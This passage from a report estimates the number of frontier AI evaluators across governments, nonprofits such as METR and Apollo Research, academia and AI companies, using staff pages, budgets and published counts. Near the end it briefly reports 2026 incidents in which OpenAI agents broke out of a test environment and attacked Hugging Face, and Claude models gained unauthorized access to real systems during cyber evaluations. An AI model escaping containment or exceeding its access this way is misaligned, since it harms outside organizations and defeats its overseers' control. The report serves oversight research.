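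In the United States, a bill before Congress would give CAISSI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it; according to Transformer, a House procedural rule had limited the bill to $20 million. If Congress approved the larger sum, CAISSI's budget would immediately exceed UK AISI's current one, but its staff would not immediately grow.

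### Evaluators elsewhere in the US government

CAISI's headcount leaves out an unknown number of federal evaluators. The center chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. A March presentation by NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists five other members: the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, the Department of War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

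The taskforce exists to bring these agencies' subject knowledge into evaluations. CAISSI announced in May that evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. A chemist at a national laboratory might write the questions for a chemical weapons test, or judge whether a model's answers would work.

Many of these people probably belong in the wide pool, since their main job is chemistry, intelligence or computer security. Others may test models full-time on classified systems, and outsiders would have no good way to count them. Even small numbers would matter, because if each of the five agencies supplied five people (an invented figure), the total of 25 would be nearly as many as CAISSI's whole staff under the lowest limit.

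According to NIST, CAISI also has agreements with organizations outside government, including METR, RAND, SecureBio, Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, that give it access to private benchmarks and data. This lets a small center run tests without having to write them. The people who wrote the tests already appear in the counts for those organizations, so adding them to CAISI's total would count them twice.

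### The EU and the other national institutes

McAleese's figure of 50 for the European AI Office covers the entire office, and he gives no separate figure for its safety unit. It could be too low, like his figure for UK AISI, and still greatly overstate the number of testers. Under the EU's code, developers evaluate their own models and look for external evaluators, so much of the office's work is presumably reading the results. Staff who read them need to recognize a weak evaluation, and some could surely run one, but the 50 also includes people with other jobs, such as lawyers who check whether developers met deadlines.

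The New York Times names seven more countries with institutes similar to the British one: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. South Korea has one too. Some of these institutes might employ their own testers, while others might be small offices that coordinate work at universities and existing laboratories. A coordinating office would have few staff of its own even if many evaluators contributed to its work, so ranking the countries by headcount could put them in the wrong order.

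Access to models also matters. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to get it for safety testing. Equally able engineers at institutes in other countries may have had little practice with unreleased frontier models. They can gain useful experience on public models, but that doesn't include some of the hardest parts of testing before release, such as working with a version whose safeguards the developer has removed.

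Staff exchanges could also lead to the same evaluator being counted in two institutes' figures. The Australian institute opened in 2026 and in May signed an agreement with UK AISI that could lead to such exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

### The figures together

A dash in the table means this count has no figure for that institute, not that the figure is zero. Some of these institutes may publish their own figures.

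| Body | Staff | Rough number who test models | Annual budget | Basis and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical, perhaps 150 in all | 50 to 67 | £66 million | AI Security Institute, June 2026; DSIT, July 2026 |
| CAISSI | Fewer than 33 to 67, all roles | Fewer than 17 to 33 | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Calculated from Transformer, July 2026 |
| European AI Office | About 50, all roles | — | — | McAleese's estimate, September 2025 |
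| Other US agencies in TRAINS | — | — | — | — |
| Australia | — | — | — | — |
| Canada | — | — | — | — |
| China | — | — | — | — |
| France | — | — | — | — |
| India | — | — | — | — |
| Japan | — | — | — | — |
| Singapore | — | — | — | — |
| South Korea | — | — | — | — |

The figures for testers are guesses. For UK AISI, the guess is that between half and two thirds of 100 technical staff test models. For CAISI, it is half of the whole staff, a lower share of a broader group, because the center has so much other work. Besides the center's evaluations, the NIST presentation describes draft guidelines on automated testing, publications on statistics and on monitoring models after release, and forthcoming guidelines on the security of AI agents. The center had also asked the public for comments on agent security and received about 400 submissions. Some of its engineers no doubt both write guidelines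 and run tests, so the number of people who do some testing would be higher than the full-time equivalent.

Together the two institutes might therefore have 60 to 100 people who test frontier models, probably most of them at UK AISI. The lower figure is half of UK AISI's technical staff plus about ten people at CAISSI, and the upper figure is two thirds of UK AISI's technical staff plus the highest limit for CAISSI.

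The number of staff who write policy is even less certain. UK AISI would have about 50 non-technical staff by McAleese's ratio, but these include people who run operations, recruit and manage budgets. The other half of CAISI's staff would be at most 17 to 33 people, who would have to cover administration, guidelines, company partnerships and work with other governments. Someone who drafts a guideline on how to test models may know as much about evaluation as the person running the tests, so some of these staff belong in the wide pool.

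## Rosters, publications and training records outside companies and governments

Third-party evaluators outside government mostly work at small organizations, some of which name their staff on their websites. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best known, together name more than 50 technical staff. These team pages are a better basis for a count than an outsider's estimate, although they rarely show who tests models.

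### METR and Apollo Research

One version of METR's team page lists 25 technical staff and 7 people in operations, while another lists 27 and 6. Neither version's total includes leaders or policy staff, so METR has more than 32 people. McAleese's estimate of 31 was close but slightly low.

METR's technical staff don't spend all their time on evaluations. The organization used to concentrate on measuring what AI agents can do, but it now also studies whether agents might take actions nobody intended and investigates incidents. An engineer investigating an incident may go weeks without testing a new model.

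People also move between these organizations. METR's technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, who was previously chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control. Adding METR's current staff page to an old list of Redwood's staff would count him twice.

Apollo Research lists 36 staff, of whom 27 are "members of technical staff". The other nine are three executives, three governance researchers and three people in operations or finance. McAleese put Apollo at 19 in September 2025, and Brundage and colleagues at 15 to 20 in January 2026, so it either grew quickly or was larger than outsiders thought.

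Evaluators probably account for only part of the growth, because Apollo also builds tools for monitoring AI agents, and the job title doesn't show who builds them and who tests models. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its research agenda has also moved from evaluations for scheming to the "Science of Scheming", which studies whether and how scheming will arise in future systems.

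An older job advertisement, Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, names the evaluation team's 11 members. Nine of them are still on the current team page. Some may no longer run evaluations, but all nine have done so, so nine is a reasonable minimum for the number of qualified people at Apollo. The maximum is 27, its entire technical staff.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, as the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That commits more than a fifth of its 27 technical staff to one developer. If all 27 did nothing else, Apollo could fill four such teams at a time, or complete 12 four-month projects a year. Its nine experienced evaluators alone could fill one team.

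### The other testers, and how often the same names recur

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, and it often describes the tests done before release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organizations that carried them out. The developers did 68% of them internally, which leaves about 166, or just over two per card.

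The number of outside testing organizations must be much smaller than 166, because the same ones recur across developers. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, some of the main releases of 2026, both include weaknesses found by UK AISI. METR separately tested GPT-5.6 Sol and has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo says it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025.

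System cards can't provide a complete list of testers, however. Some mention outside testing without naming anyone, and Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often does this. A count based on the cards would miss any evaluator who works only for developers that withhold names.

Three other lists help fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues give four examples of specialized private evaluators and also name the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organizations set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. The third list is the four organizations in OpenAI's November pilot.

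| Organization | Example in Brundage and colleagues | Founder of the AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI pilot, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | yes | yes | yes |
| Apollo Research | yes | no | yes |
| SecureBio | yes | yes | no |
| Transluce | no | yes | yes |
| Irregular | yes | no | no |
| Goodfire | no | no | yes |
| RAND | no | yes | no |
| AVERI | no | yes | no |
| Princeton HAL | no | yes | no |
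| The Collective Intelligence Project | no | yes | no |
| Meridian Labs | no | yes | no |

The three lists have 16 entries but only 11 different organizations, and METR is the only one on all three. The organizations do different work. SecureBio assesses biological risk, and Transluce is known for evaluations that examine a model's internals as well as its answers. AVERI is Brundage's own institute. RAND is a large policy research organization where most employees don't work on testing models.

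The OpenAI pilot shows how a specialist in a neighboring field can become an evaluator. Goodfire specializes in interpretability. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), its researchers will observe training and help identify unwanted behavior, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are sufficient. METR will look for dangerous behavior that OpenAI's tests missed, and may also check whether the company's own systems would have caught it. A count limited to people who run dangerous-capability tests would include only some of these researchers.

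A full list would also include FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test whether a model's safeguards hold; Palisade Research and Redwood Research, which do related work; and EquiStamp, a commercial evaluation company. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that the company had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark.

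That makes 17 organizations. The founders of the AI Evaluator Forum are all in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Brundage and colleagues know of no Chinese system that outsiders tested before release. Chinese sources might add some names, but probably of people who test models already available to the public.

If each of the 15 organizations besides METR and Apollo has 3 to 10 people who test frontier models, together they have 45 to 150. The range of 3 to 10 is a guess, and it affects the total more than the exact figures for METR and Apollo do. Someone could replace it with a count within a few days by reading the 15 team pages and asking each organization who runs its tests.

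### From papers to people

Publications cover university researchers, whom lists of evaluation companies mostly miss. The best-known count is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or around 2% of all AI research. CSET's figure is a count of papers. Turning it into a number of people requires two more quantities:

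people = papers × average authors per paper ÷ average papers per author

If 30,000 papers had an average of four authors each, and each author appeared on an average of two of the papers, there would be 60,000 authors, more than fifty times McAleese's total of 1,100 for the whole AI safety field. Both averages are invented, but no plausible pair would bring the result close to 1,100.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as AI safety. A broad database search will pick up work on making image classifiers more reliable, for example, and someone can do that for an entire career without working on a frontier model. The period covered also matters, because a doctoral student who wrote one paper in 2018 and then joined a bank is still listed as an author.

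Publication databases may also count two researchers called J. Wang as one person, or one researcher who publishes under two spellings as two. Good databases use institutions, co-authors and identification numbers to separate people, but errors remain. An analyst can require at least three papers per person, which excludes many students and occasional contributors, but it also excludes new evaluators, and many good evaluators are new because the field is young.

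*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines 248 third-party sources that evaluate AI models for issues such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Assuming an average of five authors per source, that would be 1,240 people if nobody appeared twice and 620 if everyone appeared twice. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of people who work on the broader effects of AI systems, has more than 500 members. These figures suggest that at least several hundred people study evaluation in some form, but most of what they study is outside dangerous-capability testing.

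Even when a paper is directly about testing frontier models, its author list can be a misleading guide to who can run the tests. A search for work on frontier AI evaluation would surely find Brundage and colleagues' paper, which has 48 authors. Five of them gave METR or Apollo as their affiliation, but none of the five is among the technical staff on those organizations' team pages. Apollo's two are its chief governance officer and a governance researcher. They may be excellent judges of what an audit should cover, but a government that recruited from the author list to run agent tests would find fewer engineers than it expected.

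Counting authors also overstates how many people are ready to evaluate frontier systems, even when the authors are engineers. Many benchmark papers test only models that anyone can use through a website or a programming interface. Their authors can write test items and analyze scores, two of the skills an evaluation requires, but they may never have worked with a model whose safeguards the developer had removed or had to finish an evaluation before a release date.

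Publication records can undercount people whose best work is confidential. Private evaluators publish a lot of research but little about specific audits, which Brundage and colleagues attribute largely to the evaluators' contracts with developers. Someone who spends two years testing unreleased models under such contracts could have no papers. Infrastructure engineers are also easy to miss, since authors may thank them only in the acknowledgments or not at all.

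There is no good factor for converting a count of authors into a count of evaluators, because counting authors includes people, mostly at universities, who are not evaluators and misses evaluators at testing organizations, companies and government institutes. Publication records are most useful as a recruiting list for the wide pool. An academic who has published a widely used agent benchmark could probably contribute to an evaluation within weeks.

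### Trainees

Several programs train people for AI safety research. MATS, the largest of the well-known ones, pairs trainees with established researchers for several months. Its summer 2025 cohort had close to 100 people, and it reports that at least three quarters of its alumni go on to work in AI safety. ARENA, a shorter course in machine-learning engineering, takes around 30 people at a time and has a unit on evaluating language models.

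Those figures cover AI safety as a whole, and only some graduates go into evaluation. If graduates spread across the field as existing staff do, about 17% would become evaluators, which is the share of active technical FTEs in McAleese's "Evals" category. At that rate, if the programs together produced 250 graduates a year and three quarters of them took jobs in AI safety, about 32 of those 190 or so new staff would be evaluators.

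I would not rely on 32 for planning. The 250 is an assumption, and some people attend both programs and would be counted twice. Others already worked in the field before they started. The 17% could be too high or too low, since new graduates may go disproportionately to whichever organizations are hiring. Still, the calculation suggests that training adds tens of evaluators per year, not hundreds, which is considerable for a group this small.

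What trainees do during the program also matters. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on interviews to develop a framework for reporting AI evaluations, and came partly from work that MATS supported with stipends for two researchers. Such work helps prepare a trainee to write or review evaluation reports, but a trainee could do it well without learning elicitation. Someone who spent the same months building agent tests would be ready for a different role.

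Training programs should add few people to a count of those working now. Graduates with jobs at METR, Apollo or UK AISI are already included in those organizations' staff figures. People still in training mostly belong in the wide pool, except for a few whose projects amount to full-time evaluation of frontier models.

### The assurance industry

The widest measure covers the AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems meet legal, technical or ethical requirements. A market assessment that the British government published in November 2024 estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom sold AI assurance products or services and had 12,572 employees. The government repeated the figure of 524 firms in its September 2025 plan for the industry.

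Only 84 of the 524 firms specialized in AI assurance. Across all the firms, the average was 24 employees, so the specialists would employ about 2,000 people if they were of average size. They are probably smaller, since the other firms include established businesses that do assurance alongside other work.

Most of these employees check how a customer uses AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and says that only the screening may need independent evaluation. An assurance firm might test the screening for discrimination and check that a manager can overrule it. To do this, the firm needs to know employment law and statistics, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a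 pathogen.

Limited access is another reason. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies using other people's AI rarely have the developer information they need to evaluate their own systems. Their assurance providers will usually lack it too. Conventional security auditing has plenty of experienced people and established standards, but much less experience of risks specific to AI. Brundage and colleagues contrast mature services such as penetration testing with the less developed work of protecting model weights and resisting attacks designed for machine-learning systems.

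The British figure therefore can't be used to estimate the number of evaluators. If 1% of the 12,572 employees could test a frontier model today, that would be 126 people, more than METR and Apollo employ together. If only 0.1% could, it would be 13, and the survey contains no evidence favoring either share.

Large firms could still quickly increase the number of people who are evaluators by job title. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to create a full evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Accenture could assign more people to it than METR and Apollo have combined. The new evaluators' skill would depend on whom Accenture chose and how much they learned from Anthropic's staff.

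Official registers may eventually provide better data. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations apply to become recognized independent verifiers of AI systems by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. They must have this status by 2028, and a companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has a pilot program for up to five such organizations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

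A register of organizations won't by itself show how many evaluators there are, since Kalkar and colleagues expect verifiers to range from established firms to individual consultants. It would also mix people who check hiring software with people who test frontier models. Regulators could fix both problems by asking applicants how many of their staff have run a frontier evaluation in the past year, and for which risks.

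### A low and a high figure

The estimate below covers the narrow pool outside AI companies and governments. It leaves out the assurance industry because its few frontier evaluators mostly either work at organizations already in the table or can't be counted separately from their colleagues.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 13 | 27 | Half of 25 technical staff, or all 27 |
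| Apollo Research | 9 | 27 | Remaining members of the earlier evaluation team, or all technical staff |
| The 15 other organizations | 45 | 150 | A guess of 3 or 10 people each |
| Other academics, independent researchers and trainees | 0 | 50 | A guess |
| **Total** | **67** | **254** | |

That rounds to between 70 and 250 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had "only a few hundred" full-time employees focused on frontier AI. If that means 300, and UK AISI and CAISI account for 125 to 200 of them, the nonprofits have 100 to 175. That falls within the first range, although Brundage and colleagues counted employees of all kinds and left out commercial testers such as EquiStamp.

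## Staff inside AI companies, and how concentrated the pool is

AI companies do most of the testing of their own models but don't publish how many people do it. Rough estimates range from 45 to 240 people, or about a quarter to a third of all frontier model evaluators, although the true share could be much lower or higher.

### What is known about each company

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now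 responsible for risks such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

This can distort a count of evaluators even if the tests haven't changed. Someone who searched job titles for "Preparedness" in June and again in September could have recorded a large fall in OpenAI's evaluators while the same people were still doing the same work.

Counting all of OpenAI's safety staff would avoid that problem but include many people who don't test models. The previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, oversaw the preparedness evaluations, but also alignment and the reward systems that OpenAI uses in training. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that when he left in July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. That will probably make it harder for outsiders to tell safety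 staff from other researchers.

Anthropic has at least two teams that test models, but gives no headcount for either. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes a group that tries to establish the full extent of the models' abilities, with a focus on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The group also does other work, such as a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. The *Alignment* page describes a second team that checks whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of circumstances, and also develops the methods and data for training them to do so.

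The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about the quality of testing at nine companies. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. The index credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, so Anthropic presumably employs several people with this skill, which is one of the scarcest in evaluation.

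Meta received a D+ for risk assessment. In September 2025, McAleese put the safety and alignment group in its superintelligence division at 5 full-time equivalent staff.

xAI received a D−, and the index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. The reviewers also criticized gaps in xAI's dangerous-capability evaluations, such as the absence of data on AI research and development. So xAI does run some evaluations, and somebody must be doing that work, perhaps alongside another job.

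The three Chinese developers in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, got an F for risk assessment. The grades reflect what the reviewers could find out about the companies' testing, so the companies may still have staff who test models. Alibaba, for instance, divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team, so a search for a single safety department would miss some of the staff.

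Information is scarcest for the companies with the lowest grades. The institute's survey includes a section on safety practices and teams, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). McAleese's list has no entry for xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

### Olson's tally

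The best-known count of company safety staff comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson reported that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy.

Olson had asked the companies for figures, but they declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The firm deliberately defined safety work broadly, looking for people who align models with human values, keep them secure or try to prevent them from harming users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find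 flaws.

Other figures attributed to the column are less reliable. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on an aggregator site, puts safety staff at 3.4% of the workforce, with roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The percentage is 373 divided by 11,000, but the companies had more than 11,000 employees, so the true share would be slightly lower. The OpenAI and xAI figures do not appear in the column as Mint republished it, and Mentat describes them as "reported" without naming a source.

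The column gives a figure for only one company, 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so safety staff would be about 5% of its workforce. The other three companies together would have 254 safety staff among roughly 8,700 employees, or about 3%.

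OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees work to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety work was part of all its key teams. Companies have an obvious interest in looking well staffed, but Olson acknowledges that Glass.ai probably missed some employees with little public information about their work.

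### Why the two counts differ fourfold

Glass.ai's total is about four times the 90 technical FTEs that McAleese estimated at AI companies in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | No separate figure |
| OpenAI | 15 | No separate figure |
| Meta | 5 | Not covered |
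| xAI | Not listed | No separate figure |
| **Total** | **90** | **373** |

The two counts cover slightly different sets of companies, but this explains almost none of the gap between them. If xAI has three safety staff, Glass.ai counted 370 people at the three companies that both counts cover, and McAleese counted 85.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each source defines safety staff. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Someone who trains ChatGPT to respond well to a suicidal user would count as safety staff for Glass.ai but probably wouldn't appear in McAleese's estimate. Policy staff may explain a little more, since McAleese lists another 20 people in governance roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately from the technical staff.

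Glass.ai's count is harder to interpret because it may include bug bounty participants, who aren't employees. Anthropic's program has "hundreds of participants", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Glass.ai's total for Anthropic is 119, so it cannot have included most of these participants, but even 20 would make up a sixth of that total.

Growth also contributed to the gap between McAleese's count of 40 and the figure of 119. Observer reports that Anthropic's workforce more than doubled within months in 2025. If its safety staff had doubled after McAleese's count, it would have grown from 40 to 80, closing about half the gap. This is only an illustration, because some of the growth came before September and a company can hire salespeople much faster than safety researchers.

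If the figure of roughly 200 for OpenAI is correct, it would account for nearly two thirds of the gap and leave only about 50 for Google DeepMind, not far above McAleese's 30. McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI looks low for a company with separate research leaders for three kinds of dangerous capability. Earlier departures may have reduced the number of people he could find. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI had left by August 2024.

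### The share of safety researchers at companies

McAleese's list has 604 FTEs at active technical safety organizations. The companies' 90 are about 15% of them, and the other 514 work elsewhere. Replacing the 90 with Glass.ai's 373 and leaving the other 514 unchanged gives a very different result:

373 / (373 + 514) = 42%

The 42% is almost certainly too high because it uses a broad definition of safety work inside companies and a narrow one outside them. A search as broad as Glass.ai's would also find more people at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Suppose it multiplied the outside number by k. The companies' share would then be

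373 / (373 + 514k)

The share falls to 27% if k is 2 and returns to 15% if k is about 4, the same factor by which Glass.ai's company count exceeds McAleese's. Nobody knows k, but it must be above 1. Correcting only McAleese's figure for UK AISI, from 50 to 100, reduces the companies' share from 42% to 40%.

Both percentages describe safety researchers, so neither is an estimate of how many evaluators work at companies. A company may have many interpretability researchers but few testers.

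### A combined tally of evaluators

A direct estimate has to start with evaluators, even though it requires more guesses. The following tally covers only the narrow pool.

The low estimate of company staff is 45, assuming half of McAleese's 90 are evaluators. It leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, although they must have at least a few testers.

The high estimate of 237 evaluators is half of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted, or 187, plus 50 for companies it did not cover, mainly Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers. Half is generous because Glass.ai defined safety staff so broadly.

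The government figures also need to include bodies other than UK AISI and the American center, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026). There are ten of these: eight national institutes, the European AI Office, and several other US agencies counted as one body. The tally assumes that each of the ten has between 1 and 10 evaluators.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | 50 | 67 | Half to two thirds of 100 technical staff |
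| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | 10 | 33 | A rough minimum, and half of the highest staff limit |
| Ten other government bodies | 10 | 100 | A guess of 1 to 10 at each |
| Third-party organizations | 67 | 204 | Team pages for METR and Apollo Research; a guess for 15 others |
| Other academics, independent researchers and trainees | 0 | 50 | A guess |
| AI companies | 45 | 237 | Half of two counts of safety staff, with 50 added to the high figure |
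| **Total** | **182** | **691** | |

Rounded, that is between 180 and 700 people. The figures date from September 2025 to November 2026. Many of these organizations were hiring during that period, so the low figures are more likely to be out of date than the high ones. The third-party row includes some university staff because one of the 15 organizations is a research group at Princeton.

Companies employ 25% of the evaluators in the low column and 34% in the high one. The true share could fall outside that range, because some rows may be too high while others are too low. It would be 9% with the low figure for companies and the high figures for everyone else, and 63% with the reverse.

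The companies' complaints about Glass.ai suggest that the share may be near the upper end. If Glass.ai missed as many safety staff as it found, the high figure for companies would be 423 and the high total would be 877, so companies would employ 48% of evaluators.

System cards also suggest that companies employ a larger share of evaluators. Companies do 68% of the evaluations in the cards, which is a little surprising if they have only a third of the evaluators. One explanation is that the tally misses company staff. But outsiders also do a lot of work that never appears in a system card, such as testing models after release, writing benchmarks and preparing confidential reports for governments. An internal evaluation may also take less labor if the company can rerun an earlier test on a new version of the model. The 68% is therefore a poor substitute for a headcount, although it is a reason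 to doubt the 9% case.

The pool is more concentrated by employer than the company share suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have nearly all the company staff in both source counts. Together with UK AISI, they would employ about half of all evaluators in the low column and a little over a third in the high one. A hiring freeze or a wave of resignations at any of the four could noticeably change the number of people doing this work worldwide.

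### What the company headcount leaves out

A company can add testers much faster by reassigning engineers from other work than by hiring. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 engineers to safety-related work in August 2026, more people than Glass.ai had found in all of the company's safety roles five months earlier.

The tally of evaluators should not include the 150, since some of them may have been securing computers or improving training. But if only one in five tested models, Anthropic would have gained 30 testers, more than METR's entire technical staff. These engineers already knew the company's software and had permission to use its models. A nonprofit or government institute that wanted 30 more testers would have to recruit them, and conflicts of interest limit how many it could borrow from a developer.

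A company that moves engineers off product work during a crisis can also move them back when it ends, and outsiders may never notice.

Staff who trained a model also know things that are hard to learn from outside, such as which behaviors the training rewarded, which problems appeared in earlier versions and how the company tried to fix them. They can compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Without this information, an evaluator who sees a model behaving badly may not be able to tell whether the training, the prompt or the software around the model caused it.

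Companies have begun to share some of this access with outsiders. According to thezvi, assessors in the pilot that OpenAI announced in November 2026 can get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will use such access to examine whether training gave a model incentives to subvert its developers' intentions, which would be very hard to check by sending prompts to the finished model.

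Their access is still far from an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

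Anthropic has gone further with METR, giving six of its researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* includes a reaction from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests. Krell works for a security vendor and did not take part in the project, but staffing figures support his argument. Glass.ai found 20 times as many safety staff at Anthropic, and Anthropic says that figure is too low.

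Automation makes headcounts even less informative. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for bypassing its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would work at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reported meeting the goal in October, after its staff compared an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September and tested its biological weapons safeguards.

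Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covers one narrow task, finding ways around a particular set of filters. But if the result holds up, a small team with this system can do work that previously took hundreds of people, and outsiders without a similar system would need many more people to match it. AI companies could therefore have a larger share of the world's testing capacity than of its evaluators.

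### What outsiders have found

These advantages haven't made company staff better at everything. UK AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even though the companies had had access to the models for longer and knew more about how they worked. Company testers might have found those weaknesses eventually. Boise State Public Radio also reports that outside researchers have identified safety loopholes that the companies missed.

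A clearer case is METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and its main technical contact for METR, later wrote that METR had "revealed the scale of this incident". His account deserves some weight because he was crediting outsiders for work his own team had taken part in.

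Anthropic's experience that month shows that a large team can overlook something in its own records. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic's staff to review the transcripts of their own cyber evaluations, where they found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one. Since a third party supplied the environment, the case doesn't show that outsiders are more careful.

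Outsiders may catch things that insiders miss because they make different assumptions and have less reason to hope that a model will pass, but they also depend on insiders. Korbak helped METR understand what had happened at OpenAI, and in October OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers who had worked on the investigation, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The three were a small share of OpenAI's safety staff by any estimate, but METR lost its main technical contact.

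## Signs of shortage: vacancies, pay, audit demand and the incidents of 2026

Whether 180 to 700 evaluators worldwide are enough depends on how much work there is for them. The clearest signs of a shortage would be evaluation jobs that stay open for months at good pay, or audits that nobody has time to do. There is little direct evidence of either. The indirect evidence includes the wording of an American job notice, a few pay figures, a rough price for an audit and accounts of how evaluators handled the incidents of July 2026.

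### Vacancies

The job notice for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team uses direct-hire authority for occupations in which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a "severe shortage of candidates". US agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans, but direct-hire authority lets them skip both steps. A severe shortage of candidates is one of the legal grounds for using this authority, so the phrase is a legal category and doesn't measure how scarce candidates are.

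The category also covers much more than evaluation. The job belongs to federal occupation series 2210, information technology management, which includes network administrators and computer security staff. NIST could struggle to hire those people while having plenty of good applicants for evaluation jobs, or the reverse.

Some conditions of the job may discourage qualified people from applying. The appointment appears to be temporary, since NIST can extend it for up to four years without another competition. A recruit may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. An engineer with a permanent offer elsewhere could reasonably turn this down. CAISI would then be short of staff even if qualified people were common.

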